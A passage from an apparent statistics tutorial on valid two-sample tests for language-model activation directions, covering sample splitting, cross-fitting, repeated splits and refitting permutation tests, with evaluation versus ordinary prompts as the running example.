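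Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming sparsity, meaning that only a few genes differ between groups and each component involves only a few genes. This is plausible for genes, which work in small correlated modules, but less so for a language model's activations, where a property may be spread over many coordinates. For activations, it may be easier to reduce the error in û directly. Principal components need no labels, so a researcher can easily estimate them from many thousands of other prompts, provided those prompts come from the same population.

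Zhang and colleagues prove that the plug-in test remains valid without the correction when δ·û shrinks faster than 1/√n, a condition they call approximate orthogonality. This holds, for instance, if û puts weight only on genes whose means do not differ. In one simulation, with 250 and 50 samples and 300 variables in 30 correlated blocks, the means differed only in the second block. A sparse estimate of the first component put most of its weight on the first block, and its plug-in statistic was close to normal. Ordinary principal component analysis spread small weights over all 300 variables, including those whose means differed, and the type I error rate rose.

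### When the groups are equal and there is no direction to find

The first principal component is a safe direction for testing the global null, but it may capture little of the difference between the groups. A direction trained to separate them will usually have more power. But if the means are equal, no direction separates the groups best, and the population quantity that the classifier estimates is zero. A logistic lasso, a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero, then returns a vector of zeros in some samples, leaving no direction to project onto. In other samples it returns noise that changes with the training data. The usual proofs that a statistic combined over several splits is normal require û to converge to a fixed vector, so they no longer apply.

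The anchored projection test of Zhang and colleagues replaces the classifier's direction β̂ with

û = v̂ + wₙβ̂

where v̂ is the estimated first principal component and wₙ is a weight that grows with the sample size. If the groups do not differ, β̂ is close to zero, and v̂ keeps the direction well defined. If they do differ, the growing weight lets β̂ take over. In practice they use wₙ = √n and drop β̂ altogether when its length is below n^(−1/3). With n = 100 the weight is 10 and the threshold about 0.22, so β̂ is either absent or contributes a vector more than twice as long as v̂.

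A researcher who splits the data once and uses the difference-of-means direction does not need the anchor, because that direction is never exactly zero and is treated as a constant after a single split. The anchor is useful with a sparse classifier, or when the researcher rotates the halves and adds up the results.

### Simulations and the lupus data

Zhang and colleagues compared these tests on simulated data with 1,000 variables and 100, 300 or 500 samples per group, repeating each setting 1,000 times. They set many entries to exactly zero, as in real gene counts. They also included Chen and Qin's 2010 test for a difference in means, which does not involve choosing a direction.

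| True state of the data | Plug-in on first component | One-step correction | Anchored | Chen and Qin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means equal | correct rate in larger samples | correct rate in larger samples, too many rejections in small ones | correct rate in larger samples | correct rate in larger samples |
| Means differ, but not along the first component | rejects too often for the projected null | correct rate in larger samples | always rejects | always rejects |

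The anchored test and Chen and Qin's test correctly reject in the second row because they test the global null, which is false there. The plug-in test rejects less often, so here it is a weak test of the global null as well as an invalid test of the projected null. In a third setting, the means differed along the first component and, more strongly, along the second. The anchored test detected the stronger difference even with the first component as its anchor. The one-step test's failure in small samples matters for the running case, where n may be 50 or 100.

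The lupus data contain gene counts from 1.2 million immune cells from 162 patients and 99 healthy people. Zhang and colleagues summed the counts over each person's cells, making the person the independent unit, and tested each immune cell type separately with ten folds. In plots of the CD4 T cells, the scores had two peaks along the first and fourth principal components. Zhang and colleagues used the one-step test to check whether these peaks reflected a real difference between patients and controls. The test gave p = 0.047 for the first component and p = 0.004 for the fourth. Only the fourth passes a Bonferroni correction for the four components tested, which requires p below 0.0125. Of the 19 genes in that component, eight were also significant in gene-by-gene tests after correction for multiple comparisons, compared with one of 18 in the first component.

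The anchored test was also significant. Its classifier relied on five genes, only one of which appeared in the first component. The direction that best separates patients from controls therefore differs from the direction of greatest variation, and a significant result for one does not imply a significant result for the other.

In a second application, Zhang and colleagues took 50 genes and, for each one, compared cells with that gene switched off to 500 untreated cells. Five of the knockouts, including STAT1, STAT2 and TYK2, changed expression in the same two gene modules, which suggests a shared function. Zhang and colleagues displayed knockouts with p below 0.05, a threshold that two or three of 50 would pass by chance.

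An earlier version of the paper, *Debiased Projected Two-Sample Comparisons for Single-Cell Expression Data* (Zhang, Lei and Roeder, 2024), notes that the result for the global null holds for any direction, not only principal components, if the direction's estimates from different training sets converge to a fixed vector.

### What the split costs

Validity comes at a price in power, and in high dimensions the price is large. Take 100 prompts of each kind, with 50 for training and 50 for testing, 4,096 dimensions and σ = 1. The training difference is δ plus noise, which has a length of about 12.8 for 50 prompts per group. A true gap of 1 is small beside that, so ŵ points almost entirely along the noise. With m training prompts per group, the gap that remains along ŵ is about

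‖δ‖² / √(‖δ‖² + 2d/m)

For a true gap of 1, this is 1/√164.84, or 0.08. The standard error from 50 test prompts per group is 0.2, so the expected t is 0.4. For a true gap of 5, it is 25/√188.84, or 1.8, and the expected t is 9. The last column of the table shows the expected t for a researcher who knew the true direction and could test on all 100 prompts per group.

| True gap | Gap along ŵ | Expected t | Power at 5 per cent level | Held-out AUROC | Expected t if direction known |
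|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 7% | 0.52 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 33% | 0.59 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 3.4 | 92% | 0.69 | 21 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 9 | almost 100% | 0.90 | 35 |

For a gap of 1, the test rejects barely more often than it would with no gap. A one-sided test is valid because the training half determines which end of ŵ counts as "evaluation", but it raises the power to only about 10 per cent. To reach 80 per cent power with a two-sided test, the researcher would need about 730 prompts per group, compared with 17 if the direction were known. A null result from a small held-out test in a wide layer is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the two kinds of prompt alike.

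These figures assume equal variance in every dimension. With 16 such dimensions instead of 4,096, a gap of 1 would shrink only to 0.78 and the expected t would be 3.9. A layer whose variance lies in few directions could give nearly as favourable a result if the true difference also lies in those directions.

The formula also shows how to divide the data. For weak signals the expected t is proportional to √(f(1 − f)), where f is the share of prompts used for training, so equal halves are best. The 80/20 split common in machine learning lowers the expected t by a fifth. When the signal is strong or the dimensions are few, ŵ is easy to estimate, so it is better to use more of the prompts for testing. With 16 dimensions and a gap of 1, the best training share is about a third. A researcher who mainly wants an accurate direction to use afterwards would do better to train on more.

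Narrowing the search for a direction helps more than any choice of f. *Finite-Sample Calibration and Power Benchmarks in Two-Sample Random-Integration Tests* (Wang, 2026) gives an exact formula for the share of the squared signal that a learned direction misses when the covariance is known up to scale and the search is limited to a fixed q-dimensional subspace. With 50 training prompts per group and a gap of 1, that share is more than 99 per cent for q = 4096 and about 27 per cent for q = 10. The subspace must contain the true difference, and the researcher must choose it without using the tested prompts. Wang also proves that learning a direction beats a given alternative test if the advantage of the ideal direction exceeds a bound on the loss from learning it. Researchers cannot check this condition from the data because it depends on the unknown signal.

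### A better direction than the difference of means

The difference-of-means direction maximises the gap between group means in raw units. A t-test divides that gap by the spread, and the direction that maximises this ratio is Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance within each group. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives noisy directions less weight. For example, if two uncorrelated dimensions have variances 100 and 1, and the group means differ by 1 in each, the difference-of-means direction weights both equally and gives a standardised separation of 0.2. The best direction almost ignores the noisy dimension and gives 1.0. A few dimensions of very large variance, such as those in the Qwen models, can weaken the difference-of-means direction in this way.

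Σ⁻¹ is hard to estimate. A covariance matrix computed from 100 training prompts has rank below 100, so in 4,096 dimensions it has no inverse. Lopes and colleagues note that even when prompts outnumber dimensions, Hotelling's test loses power as the dimension approaches the sample size. Statisticians have replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which gives the difference of means again, or with the estimate's diagonal, which rescales each coordinate and ignores correlations. Lopes and colleagues instead project the data onto k random directions and invert the resulting k × k covariance matrix. They recommend setting k to about half the total sample size, and show that this test has more power than the diagonal methods when variables are strongly correlated or when a few directions carry most of the variance.

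For matched pairs, Wang cites a 2024 method by Liu and colleagues that estimates the best direction on one part of the data and applies a t-test to the other. The test's error rate is exact for normal data. With a split, any of these choices is valid, so the researcher can pick whichever works best in cross-validation within the training half.

### Classification accuracy as the test

Many researchers train a classifier on one half of the data and test whether its accuracy on the other half exceeds chance, instead of comparing average scores. Neuroscientists often test for differences between brain states this way. Learning a classifier seems harder than deciding whether two groups differ at all, so one might expect this approach to lose a lot of statistical power.

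Ramdas and colleagues calculated the waste for two normal populations with a known common covariance and a classifier that uses Σ⁻¹ times the difference of means. Let Ψ² = δ·Σ⁻¹δ be the squared standardised separation along the best direction, and let n again be the full number of items per group. For weak signals, the power of a test depends on how far the signal shifts its statistic, in standard errors. The best possible test of the global null achieves a shift of

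nΨ² / √(8d)

and the split-sample accuracy test, by their calculation, a shift of nΨ² / √(16πd). The two depend on n, d and Ψ in the same way, so they call accuracy rate-optimal. It loses only a constant factor, about 2.5 by these formulas. That factor seems too large, because the derivation takes the variance of the estimated error rate to be 1/(2n), while n held-out items in total give 1/(4n). With the smaller variance the factor is √π, or about 1.8, which means that the accuracy test needs about 1.8 times as many items as the best test for the same power.

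The t-test on held-out scores has more power than accuracy but less than the best test. In the same weak-signal range, its shift is nΨ²/(4√d), so it needs about 1.4 times as many items as the best test. Accuracy does worse because it reduces each score to right or wrong and ignores the margin. For the running case with a gap of 1, the shifts are 0.55 for the best test, 0.39 for the t-test and 0.31 for accuracy, so none of them is likely to detect the difference.

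In all three formulas, the number of items needed for a given power grows only as √d; the number needed to estimate the direction well grows as d. A test can therefore have high power even when the estimated direction is mostly noise. In the running case, 730 prompts per group give 80 per cent power, but the cosine between ŵ and the true direction is only about 0.2. A small held-out p-value does not mean that ŵ is close to a direction the model uses.

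Ramdas and colleagues derived their results for a known covariance, and they expect similar ones when it is unknown, if the classifier and the competing test use the same substitute for it. They also discuss two ways to get a p-value for the accuracy. Shuffling only the test half's labels tests whether this particular classifier does better than chance. Shuffling all the labels and retraining each time tests whether any classifier can be learned from such data. The second is closer to the global null, and they prefer it for testing that null. They conjecture that training on all items but one, and testing on the one left out, would recover the constant factor. They think testing a classifier on its own training items would be worse than either, even with a null distribution that allows for the optimism.

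## Theory: cross-fitting and repeated splits

With a single split, each prompt is used either to estimate the direction or to test it. Cross-fitting uses every prompt for both, but never for the same direction. The researcher divides the prompts into several folds, tests each fold along a direction estimated from the other folds, and combines the results. All 2n prompts contribute to the test, so it should have more power than a single split. However, the results from different folds are not independent. With a difference-of-means direction and thousands of dimensions, the usual way of combining them rejects a true global null about 17 per cent of the time instead of 5.

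### The procedure

1. Divide the prompts at random into K folds, usually five or ten, with the same number from each group in every fold. Keep related prompts, such as versions of one template, in the same fold.
2. For fold k, estimate a direction ŵ₋ₖ on the other K − 1 folds. Make every other choice on those folds too, including the layer, the token position and any scaling of the activations.
3. Project the prompts of fold k onto ŵ₋ₖ.
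4. Align the signs and scales of the scores across folds.
5. Compute the gap between the two groups' mean scores in each fold, and average the K gaps.
6. Estimate the variance. The usual method averages the within-group variance of the scores over the folds, calls the result s², and uses s√(2/n) as the standard error, as if all 2n scores were independent. The researcher then compares the average gap, divided by this standard error, with a standard normal distribution.

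Step 4 needs no work for a difference-of-means direction, which has length one and always points towards the evaluation prompts in the training folds. A principal component has no natural sign, so software may return opposite signs for two folds, and a real gap then cancels in the average. The researcher can flip each component to agree with a reference vector from other data, but setting the sign by the scores of the left-out fold would be double dipping. The raw outputs of a logistic-regression probe grow with the size of its weights, so their scale differs between folds. Scaling each weight vector to length one removes most of the difference. Dividing by the standard deviation of the training scores works badly in high dimensions, where a probe may give all the training prompts in a group the same score.

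The average activation of all prompts also projects differently onto each fold's direction. If that average has length 50σ in 4,096 dimensions, its projection onto an almost random direction varies by about 0.8σ from fold to fold. These offsets cancel in step 5, which compares groups only within a fold, but they make the groups overlap more if the researcher pools all the scores into one AUROC. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* avoids this by computing the rank statistic within each fold and then averaging.

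The interval from step 6 is meant to cover the average of the K true gaps ŵ₋ₖ·δ. Because projection is linear, this average equals the true gap along the average of the K vectors. A researcher who wants a monitor can therefore deploy the average vector. Many researchers instead refit the direction on all the prompts, and the interval does not strictly apply to that vector.

### Origins in semiparametric statistics

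Statisticians developed cross-fitting for problems where they must estimate a complicated function to get the one number they want. Kennedy (2022), in *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning*, gives the average effect of a treatment as an example. Estimating it from observational data requires the expected outcome for every combination of patient characteristics and treatment. Statisticians call such a function a nuisance parameter because they need it only to estimate something else. Chen and Lei (2024), in *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing*, trace cross-fitting to work on such problems in the 1980s. It became common practice through double machine learning, a framework that Chernozhukov and colleagues set out in 2018 for estimating nuisance parameters with flexible prediction methods.

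Chen and Lei divide the error of a cross-fitted estimate into three parts, which show when the method is valid.

- **Sampling noise.** This would remain even if the researcher knew the nuisance function exactly. It is an average over the whole sample, and it is approximately normal.
- **The interaction between sampling noise and error in the nuisance function.** Because the two come from different folds, this part becomes negligible as long as the estimated function converges to the true one, however slowly.
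- **Bias.** An error in the nuisance function shifts the final estimate. Flexible methods usually have errors well above 1/√n, so a shift proportional to the error would invalidate the interval.

Double machine learning reduces the bias with an influence-function correction, like the one-step correction for principal components. The remaining bias depends only on products of errors. With 10,000 observations, two errors of 0.1 each give a bias of about 0.01, or 1/√n, so the errors must shrink faster than n^(−1/4).

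In the running case, the direction acts as the nuisance parameter. If the groups differ and there are few dimensions, ŵ converges to the direction of the true difference. Under the global null, ŵ has no true direction to converge to, so the argument that the interaction becomes negligible fails.

### Why the variance is 2

Suppose both groups come from N(0, σ²I). For each fold, let zₖ be the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by its standard deviation in one dimension. Each zₖ is then a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, and the vectors of different folds are independent. The direction for fold k is proportional to the sum of the other vectors, so the t-statistic for that fold is approximately

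tₖ = zₖ · Σⱼ≠ₖ zⱼ / ‖Σⱼ≠ₖ zⱼ‖ ≈ (1/√(K−1)) Σⱼ≠ₖ gⱼₖ, where gⱼₖ = zⱼ·zₖ/√d

The approximation replaces the length of the sum with √((K−1)d), which is accurate in high dimensions. Each gⱼₖ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the values for different pairs of folds are uncorrelated. Every tₖ therefore has variance 1, so the test on any one fold is valid.

The trouble comes from adding them up. The inner product g₁₂ enters t₁, because fold 2 helped to set the direction for fold 1. It also enters t₂, because fold 1 helped to set the direction for fold 2. Any two fold statistics share exactly one such term, so their correlation is 1/(K−1). The variance of the sum is

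K + K(K−1) × 1/(K−1) = 2K

The test in step 6 is equivalent to dividing the sum by √K, which would be correct if the statistics were independent. Here the result has variance 2 for any number of folds. A normal variable with variance 2 falls outside ±1.96 in 16.6 per cent of samples.

With two folds, the correlation between the test statistics t₁ and t₂ approaches 1 in high dimensions. t₁ is z₁·z₂ divided by the length of z₂, and t₂ is the same product divided by the length of z₁, which is almost equal. The second fold therefore adds practically no information, and a researcher who treats the two statistics as independent counts one result twice.

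The error is smaller in low dimensions but does not disappear. In one dimension with two folds, the combined statistic has absolute value (|z₁| + |z₂|)/√2. This is the larger of |z₁ + z₂|/√2 and |z₁ − z₂|/√2, the absolute values of two independent standard normal variables. The test therefore rejects with probability 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent. Kim and Ramdas (2020), in *Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics*, prove that a two-fold statistic of this kind does not have a normal limit when used to test whether a mean vector is zero, which is the same problem as the running case with matched pairs.

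A real difference between the groups reduces the excess variance only gradually. The same algebra gives a variance of about 2 − c², where c is the cosine between the estimated and the true direction. With 100 prompts per group, five folds, 4,096 dimensions and a true separation of 5 standard deviations, c² is only about 0.2. The variance is then 1.8, so a nominal 95 per cent interval is too narrow and covers its target about 86 per cent of the time, even though the groups clearly differ.

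### The stability condition

*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* uses a theorem that guarantees a normal limit for cross-fitted averages if the estimation method is stable. Stability here means that replacing one training item with a fresh draw changes the score of a new item by much less than τ/√n, where τ is the standard deviation, across new items, of the score averaged over all possible training sets. In an ordinary average, one item has an influence of about 1/n, which easily satisfies the condition.

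A difference-of-means direction fails the stability condition under the global null. With m training prompts per group, replacing one prompt moves the difference between the averages by about σ√(2d)/m. That difference has length about σ√(2d/m), so the direction changes by about 1/√m and the score of a new prompt changes by about σ/√m, which is 0.11σ for m = 80. The change shrinks at the same rate as 1/√n and no faster, so collecting more prompts does not help. τ is also zero, because each direction is as likely as its opposite under the null, so a new prompt's score averages zero over training sets. The paper assumes that the corresponding quantity for its statistic stays above a positive constant.

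Its simulations nevertheless showed no inflation of the false positive rate. With 200 features, five folds and samples of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items, the cross-fitted test rejected a true null in 4.8, 5.2 and 3.6 per cent of 500 trials at the 5 per cent level. The calculation for difference-of-means directions would suggest higher rates, because the classifier in these simulations also had nothing real to learn. The test used ranks, logistic regression and two samples with the same feature vectors, and it is unclear which of these accounts for the lower rates. The paper leaves open whether cross-fitting can replace sample splitting in general for statistics whose leading term vanishes under the null.

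### Which repairs work

A single split remains valid. Kim and Ramdas prove that the distribution of its test statistic differs from the normal by at most a constant divided by the square root of the test sample size, whatever the dimension. The constant depends on how heavy-tailed the data are along any direction. In simulations with 500 observations and 2, 100 or 1,000 dimensions, the statistic's distribution stayed close to normal, even when a few directions accounted for most of the variance.

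When many directions carry similar variance, the researcher can also use the correct variance by dividing the sum of the fold statistics by √(2K) instead of √K. For weak signals, this test needs √(K/(K−1)) times as many prompts as the best test of the global null, which is 1.41 times as many with two folds, 1.12 with five and 1.05 with ten. A single equal split also needs 1.41 times as many, as expected if the second fold adds nothing. In the running case with a true gap of 1, five folds raise the expected shift of the statistic from 0.39 to 0.49 standard errors, which is still far too small to detect.

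This correction fails when a few directions dominate. Kim and Ramdas explain why for the sum of inner products over all pairs of observations. The cross-fitted sum approaches this all-pairs sum as the number of folds grows. The all-pairs sum is distributed approximately as Σ λᵢ(ξᵢ² − 1), where λᵢ is the variance in direction i and the ξᵢ are independent standard normal variables. This distribution is close to normal if many directions contribute and strongly skewed if only one does. The correction therefore can't be used when the effective dimension is near 1, as in the last layer of GPT-2 small.

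Testing each of the K folds at level 0.05/K and rejecting the null if any test rejects is valid in every dimension. Kim and Ramdas use the two-fold version to build confidence sets. But for a difference-of-means direction in high dimensions, the two tests give nearly the same result, so the procedure rejects a true null only about 2.5 per cent of the time and has less power than a single split tested at the full 5 per cent level.

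Another repair is a refitting permutation test, which repeats the whole cross-fitting procedure on shuffled labels so that its null distribution includes the shared inner products. Zhang and colleagues instead add an anchor to a sparse classifier, so that the direction still converges when the groups are equal.

### One split depends on its seed

A single split avoids these difficulties, but its result depends on the random seed that divides the prompts. In high dimensions, the t-statistic is a sum over the pairs of prompts that the split separates. A random halving separates a given pair with probability 1/2, and two random halvings of the same data both separate it with probability 1/4, so their t-statistics have a correlation of about 0.5.

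If a one-sided test has a 50 per cent chance of a significant result, two researchers who analyse the same prompts with different seeds will disagree about significance a third of the time. In *Rank-transformed subsampling*, Guo and Shah found a similar figure by simulation for a mean vector in three dimensions, where two single-split tests of the same data contradicted each other up to 30 per cent of the time. Disagreement is most common for moderate effects, because very weak effects are rarely significant and strong ones nearly always are.

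A researcher can also easily get a false positive by trying several seeds. With a correlation of 0.5, someone who tries 20 seeds and reports the smallest p-value would reject a true null about a third of the time at a nominal 5 per cent level. Fixing the seed in advance prevents this, but the result still depends on an arbitrary choice of seed.

### Combining many splits

Averaging over many splits removes most of the dependence on the seed and recovers some power. Choosing the threshold is difficult because the split statistics are correlated to an unknown degree. Many older rules are valid under any form of dependence, such as averaging the p-values and doubling the result, or averaging the z-statistics and doubling the usual threshold.

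These rules have to allow for the worst case. Guo and Shah prove that comparing an average z-statistic with the ordinary threshold can double the type I error rate, even if the splits are interchangeable. The running case is far from that worst case. The table compares the rules for a very large number of random halvings in high dimensions, where statistics from different splits have a correlation of 0.5 and their average has a standard deviation of 0.71. The last column gives the expected single-split t at which each rule rejects half the time, so lower is better.

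| One-sided rule at the 5 per cent level | Rejects a true null | Expected t needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single split | 5% | 1.64 |
| Average z above 1.64 | 1% | 1.64 |
| Average z above 3.29 | about 0.0002% | 3.29 |
| Twice the average p-value below 0.05 | 0.03% | 2.40 |
| Average z above 1.16, the correct threshold | 5% | 1.16 |

The two rules that guarantee validity under any dependence have less power than a single split. Averaging is clearly better with the correct threshold, but setting that threshold requires knowing how the splits are related.

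Liu, Yu and Li (2022), in *Multiple-Splitting Projection Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors*, split the data repeatedly. For each split, they estimate the best direction on one part of the data and run a t-test along it on the rest, which gives one p-value. Because they draw every split by the same rule, the p-values are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. They use this property to combine the p-values into a test whose error rate equals the chosen level rather than falling below it.

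Guo and Shah group this method with others that assume the split statistics are jointly normal, which leaves only their correlation to estimate. That assumption is reasonable when variance is spread over many directions, because the split statistics then sum many of the same nearly normal inner products. It fails in low dimensions. When Guo and Shah averaged 200 splits in three dimensions, the null distribution was clearly not normal, even in large samples.

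Their own method estimates the null distribution from the data. For n matched pairs, it works as follows.

1. Compute the t-statistic for each of L random splits, with L = 200 in the simulations, and average them.
2. Draw many subsamples of about n/log n pairs, and compute L split statistics on each. With 100 pairs, a subsample has 21 pairs, and the suggested settings give 400 subsamples.
3. Pool all the subsample statistics, rank them, and replace each by the standard normal value with the same rank.
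4. Average the replaced values within each subsample. Reject the null if the average from step 1 exceeds the 95th percentile of these averages.

The subsamples preserve the dependence between splits, which the researcher needs to set the threshold. If the groups really differ, the subsample statistics are also too large, which would raise the threshold and reduce power. Step 3 removes this shift by forcing the individual statistics to follow their known null distribution. Without it, the distortion shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log n), a factor that is still about a quarter at ten million observations.

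The method requires the average statistic to have a stable, continuous distribution in large samples, but it does not require the direction to converge, so it can handle the global null. In the three-dimensional simulation, it kept the error rate at 5 per cent and had almost the same power as a test that used the true null distribution. Two runs on the same data gave contradictory results less than 5 per cent of the time. The guarantee is for large samples, though, and with 100 pairs, each subsample leaves only about ten pairs for estimating a direction. The procedure also fits 80,000 directions, which takes little computation for a difference of means but a lot for a probe that has to be tuned at 32 layers.

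In *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, Fava (2025) proves a central limit theorem for averages over repeated splits or repeated cross-fitting. The theorem requires only that the fitted model converges to some limit, which need not be a good model. It makes no assumption about the model's complexity or how fast it converges. The resulting confidence interval covers the average performance of the models that the researcher trained.

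If this condition holds, the choice of scheme affects the variance only through a factor, which is 1/π for a single split that uses a share π of the data for testing, (1/π + M − 1)/M for M repeated splits, and 1 for cross-fitting. With 20 per cent of the data used for testing, a single split has a factor of 5, and ten repeated splits reduce it to 1.4. Cross-fitting reaches the minimum with any number of folds, and repeating it makes the result more reproducible without changing the limiting variance.

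A difference-of-means direction has no limit under the global null, so the theorem does not apply there. The theorem is also unreliable when researchers estimate a direction in thousands of dimensions from a hundred prompts, because the estimate is then far from its limit. It is suited to constructing an interval for the size of the difference between groups when there are many prompts, the effective dimension is low and the groups differ clearly.

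Fava also shows that the normal interval can be too narrow when comparing two models. Suppose probes at neighbouring layers converge to the same predictions. Their main sampling errors then cancel in the comparison, and the remaining errors depend on how the splits overlap. Fava develops a separate interval for such comparisons and a measure of whether there are enough repetitions for another researcher using different random splits to get a similar p-value. In data on Ghanaian households, repeated cross-fitting was better than earlier methods at detecting whether a model could predict poverty 13 years ahead.

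## Theory: valid tests that use every observation

The valid tests described so far never score a prompt with a direction estimated from that prompt. A researcher can also estimate the direction on all 2n prompts, which inflates the in-sample gap, and then work out how large the gap would be if the groups did not differ. A refitting permutation test does this by repeatedly shuffling the group labels and re-estimating the direction, while conditional selective inference calculates it mathematically. A researcher who only wants to estimate the distance between the two group averages can subtract the expected inflation from the squared distance.

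### Shuffling the labels and refitting

Under the global null, the labels "evaluation" and "ordinary" carry no information about the activations, so any other assignment of the labels would have been equally likely. Wei and colleagues built their test on this fact.

1. Run the whole analysis on the real labels and record a statistic T, such as the gap in mean scores along ŵ.
2. Pool the prompts and shuffle the labels, keeping the group sizes.
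3. Run the whole analysis again on the shuffled labels, including the estimation of a new direction, and record the new T.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffles.
5. Compute p = (1 + count) / (1 + B), where count is the number of shuffles with a T at least as large as the real one.

The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the real labelling as one more shuffle. If the null is true, the real T is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values, so p falls below 0.05 at most 5 per cent of the time. This holds for any sample size, dimension or shape of distribution.

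Step 3 matters most. Suppose the researcher keeps the original ŵ and shuffles only the labels attached to the scores. In the null example with 100 prompts per group and 4,096 dimensions, the scores already form two clusters about nine standard deviations apart. A random regrouping mixes the clusters and gives a t near zero, seldom beyond 3. The real t of 64 therefore exceeds every shuffled t, and with B = 1,000 the p-value is 0.001. If the researcher instead estimates a new direction on each shuffle, every prompt contributes to the average of its new group, and t is again near 64, so the real value is not unusual. Shuffling labels with ŵ fixed is valid only for held-out prompts.

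With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + B). *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) trained probes on a pretrained model's embeddings of brain-wave recordings, then shuffled the diagnoses across participants 100 times and refitted the probe each time. The probe separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.860, while the shuffles averaged 0.507 with a standard deviation of 0.114. No shuffle reached 0.860, so p was 1/101, or 0.0099. For distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, the AUROC was 0.670 and p was 0.099, so nine of the 100 shuffles did at least as well.

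The choice of test statistic T affects the power. In the null example, the raw gap varies by about 0.10σ around 9.05σ, and a true difference of 1σ raises it by 0.055σ. The t-statistic varies by about 3.3 around 64, mostly because its denominator is an estimate, and the same true difference raises it by 0.4. At the 5 per cent level, the power to detect this difference is about 14 per cent with the raw gap and 6 per cent with t. The raw gap matches the best test of the global null in this setting. It needs about 450 prompts per group to reach 80 per cent power, compared with about 650 for a one-sided test on a single split.

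### Everything that uses the labels must be repeated

A researcher who reports the best of 32 layers has to compare it with the best of 32 layers on each shuffle of the labels, even though the best layer will usually be a different one. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) probed four language models for the correctness of answers to medical questions, then retrained the probes on shuffled labels. The shuffled AUROC was 0.488 when averaged over all layers, but at the best layer it ranged from 0.497 to 0.622 across the 16 combinations of model and writing style. The real labels gave 0.710 to 0.770, above the shuffled AUROC on either measure. A best-layer AUROC of 0.60 would have been well above the all-layer average but within the range that shuffled labels produced at the best layer.

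The same rule applies to tuning. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) chose a classifier's regularisation strength from the data and repeated that choice in each of 1,000 permutations. Steps that ignore the labels, such as standardising each dimension over the pooled prompts, need to be done only once.

A permutation test can also leave out variation in an estimated baseline, which is easier to miss. To test whether a model saw a benchmark during training, *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) measures how well a probe separates benchmark items from reference items at each layer, and subtracts a baseline estimated from the reference items alone. The permutation test held this baseline fixed. Across different random splits, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation null. Adding this variation to the null raised the p-value of the only significant result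 from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

Refitting thousands of times can be fast. For a difference-of-means direction, the squared gap equals s·Gs/n², where G is the table of inner products between all pairs of prompts and s is the list of +1 and −1 labels. The researcher computes G once, and each shuffle then takes a fraction of a millisecond. Braun uses a similar shortcut for ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Its held-out predictions equal the labels multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the activations and the folds. With 1,000 items per set and 2,048 dimensions, building the matrix took 6.51 seconds and each shuffle took 1.19 milliseconds. Braun projected that ordinary refitting would take 1.9 hours for 2,000 shuffles. Logistic regression has no such matrix. A researcher who tunes the ridge penalty on the labels needs one matrix per candidate penalty and must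 repeat the choice on each shuffle.

Braun also tried a bootstrap that resamples the items but keeps the fitted probe fixed. At a nominal 5 per cent level, it rejected a true null in 3.0 to 8.7 per cent of simulations, compared with 2.0 to 2.5 per cent for the refitting test. The error is mild because the probe scores were out-of-fold.

### What a rejection means

A refitting permutation test addresses only the global null. Rejection shows that the groups differ somehow, and the difference may have nothing to do with the property of interest. In one of Braun's simulations, the two sets of items differed in their surface features, but the model had memorised neither. Although a permutation test on raw probe accuracy correctly rejected the null every time, it would have been wrong to take this as evidence of memorisation. In the running case, a difference in length or formatting between evaluation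 prompts and ordinary ones could lead to the same mistake.

The test can also reject when the groups have equal means but different spreads. Wei and colleagues drew 50 points from a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions and 50 from a heavier-tailed distribution with the same mean. The permutation test rejected with t as the statistic but not with the raw gap. Each point inflates its own score, and longer vectors inflate theirs more. Each real group contains vectors of similar length, so its scores bunch together. Shuffled groups mix short and long vectors, which spreads the scores and lowers t.

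Wei and colleagues prove that the raw gap gives an exact test of equal means for normal data, even if the covariances differ, provided that the groups are the same size. With unequal sizes, the proof does not apply and the test can reject far too often. For example, if the means are equal and 50 prompts have variance 2 in every dimension while 200 have variance 1, the squared gap averages 0.045d on the real labels and about 0.030d on shuffled ones, so in thousands of dimensions the test would nearly always reject. Ordinary prompts probably vary more than evaluation prompts built from a template, which is a good reason to collect equal numbers of each.

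Related prompts must be shuffled as a unit. Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces*, study how social scientists compare average text embeddings between groups of people. In their supporting information, they simulated data in which every observation appeared twice. A test that shuffled observations separately rejected a true null 73 per cent of the time, while one that shuffled each pair as a unit rejected it 4 per cent of the time. When the two copies were in opposite groups, the test that shuffled them separately never rejected the null, because it overestimated how much the gap between groups would vary.

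The test was also run on real Twitter posts, with 500 samples of 1,000 users divided at random. Shuffling users gave a rejection rate of 5 per cent and shuffling individual tweets gave 7 to 9 per cent. Hotelling's test, which assumes independent tweets, rejected 59 to 100 per cent of the time.

Shuffling whole groups limits how small p can be. With three templates per kind, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two labels leaves the gap unchanged, so p can't fall below 0.1, however many prompts each template produces. Five templates per kind lower the limit to 0.008.

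### Conditioning on the choice

A researcher can sometimes calculate the null distribution instead of simulating it. Conditional selective inference does this by working out how the statistic varies across only the samples that would have led the researcher to ask the same question.

In *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, Goeman and Solari (2022) give the example of a researcher who follows up only results with a p-value below 0.1. Under the null, the p-values that pass this filter are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so dividing them by 0.1 gives valid p-values. For example, 0.03 becomes 0.3.

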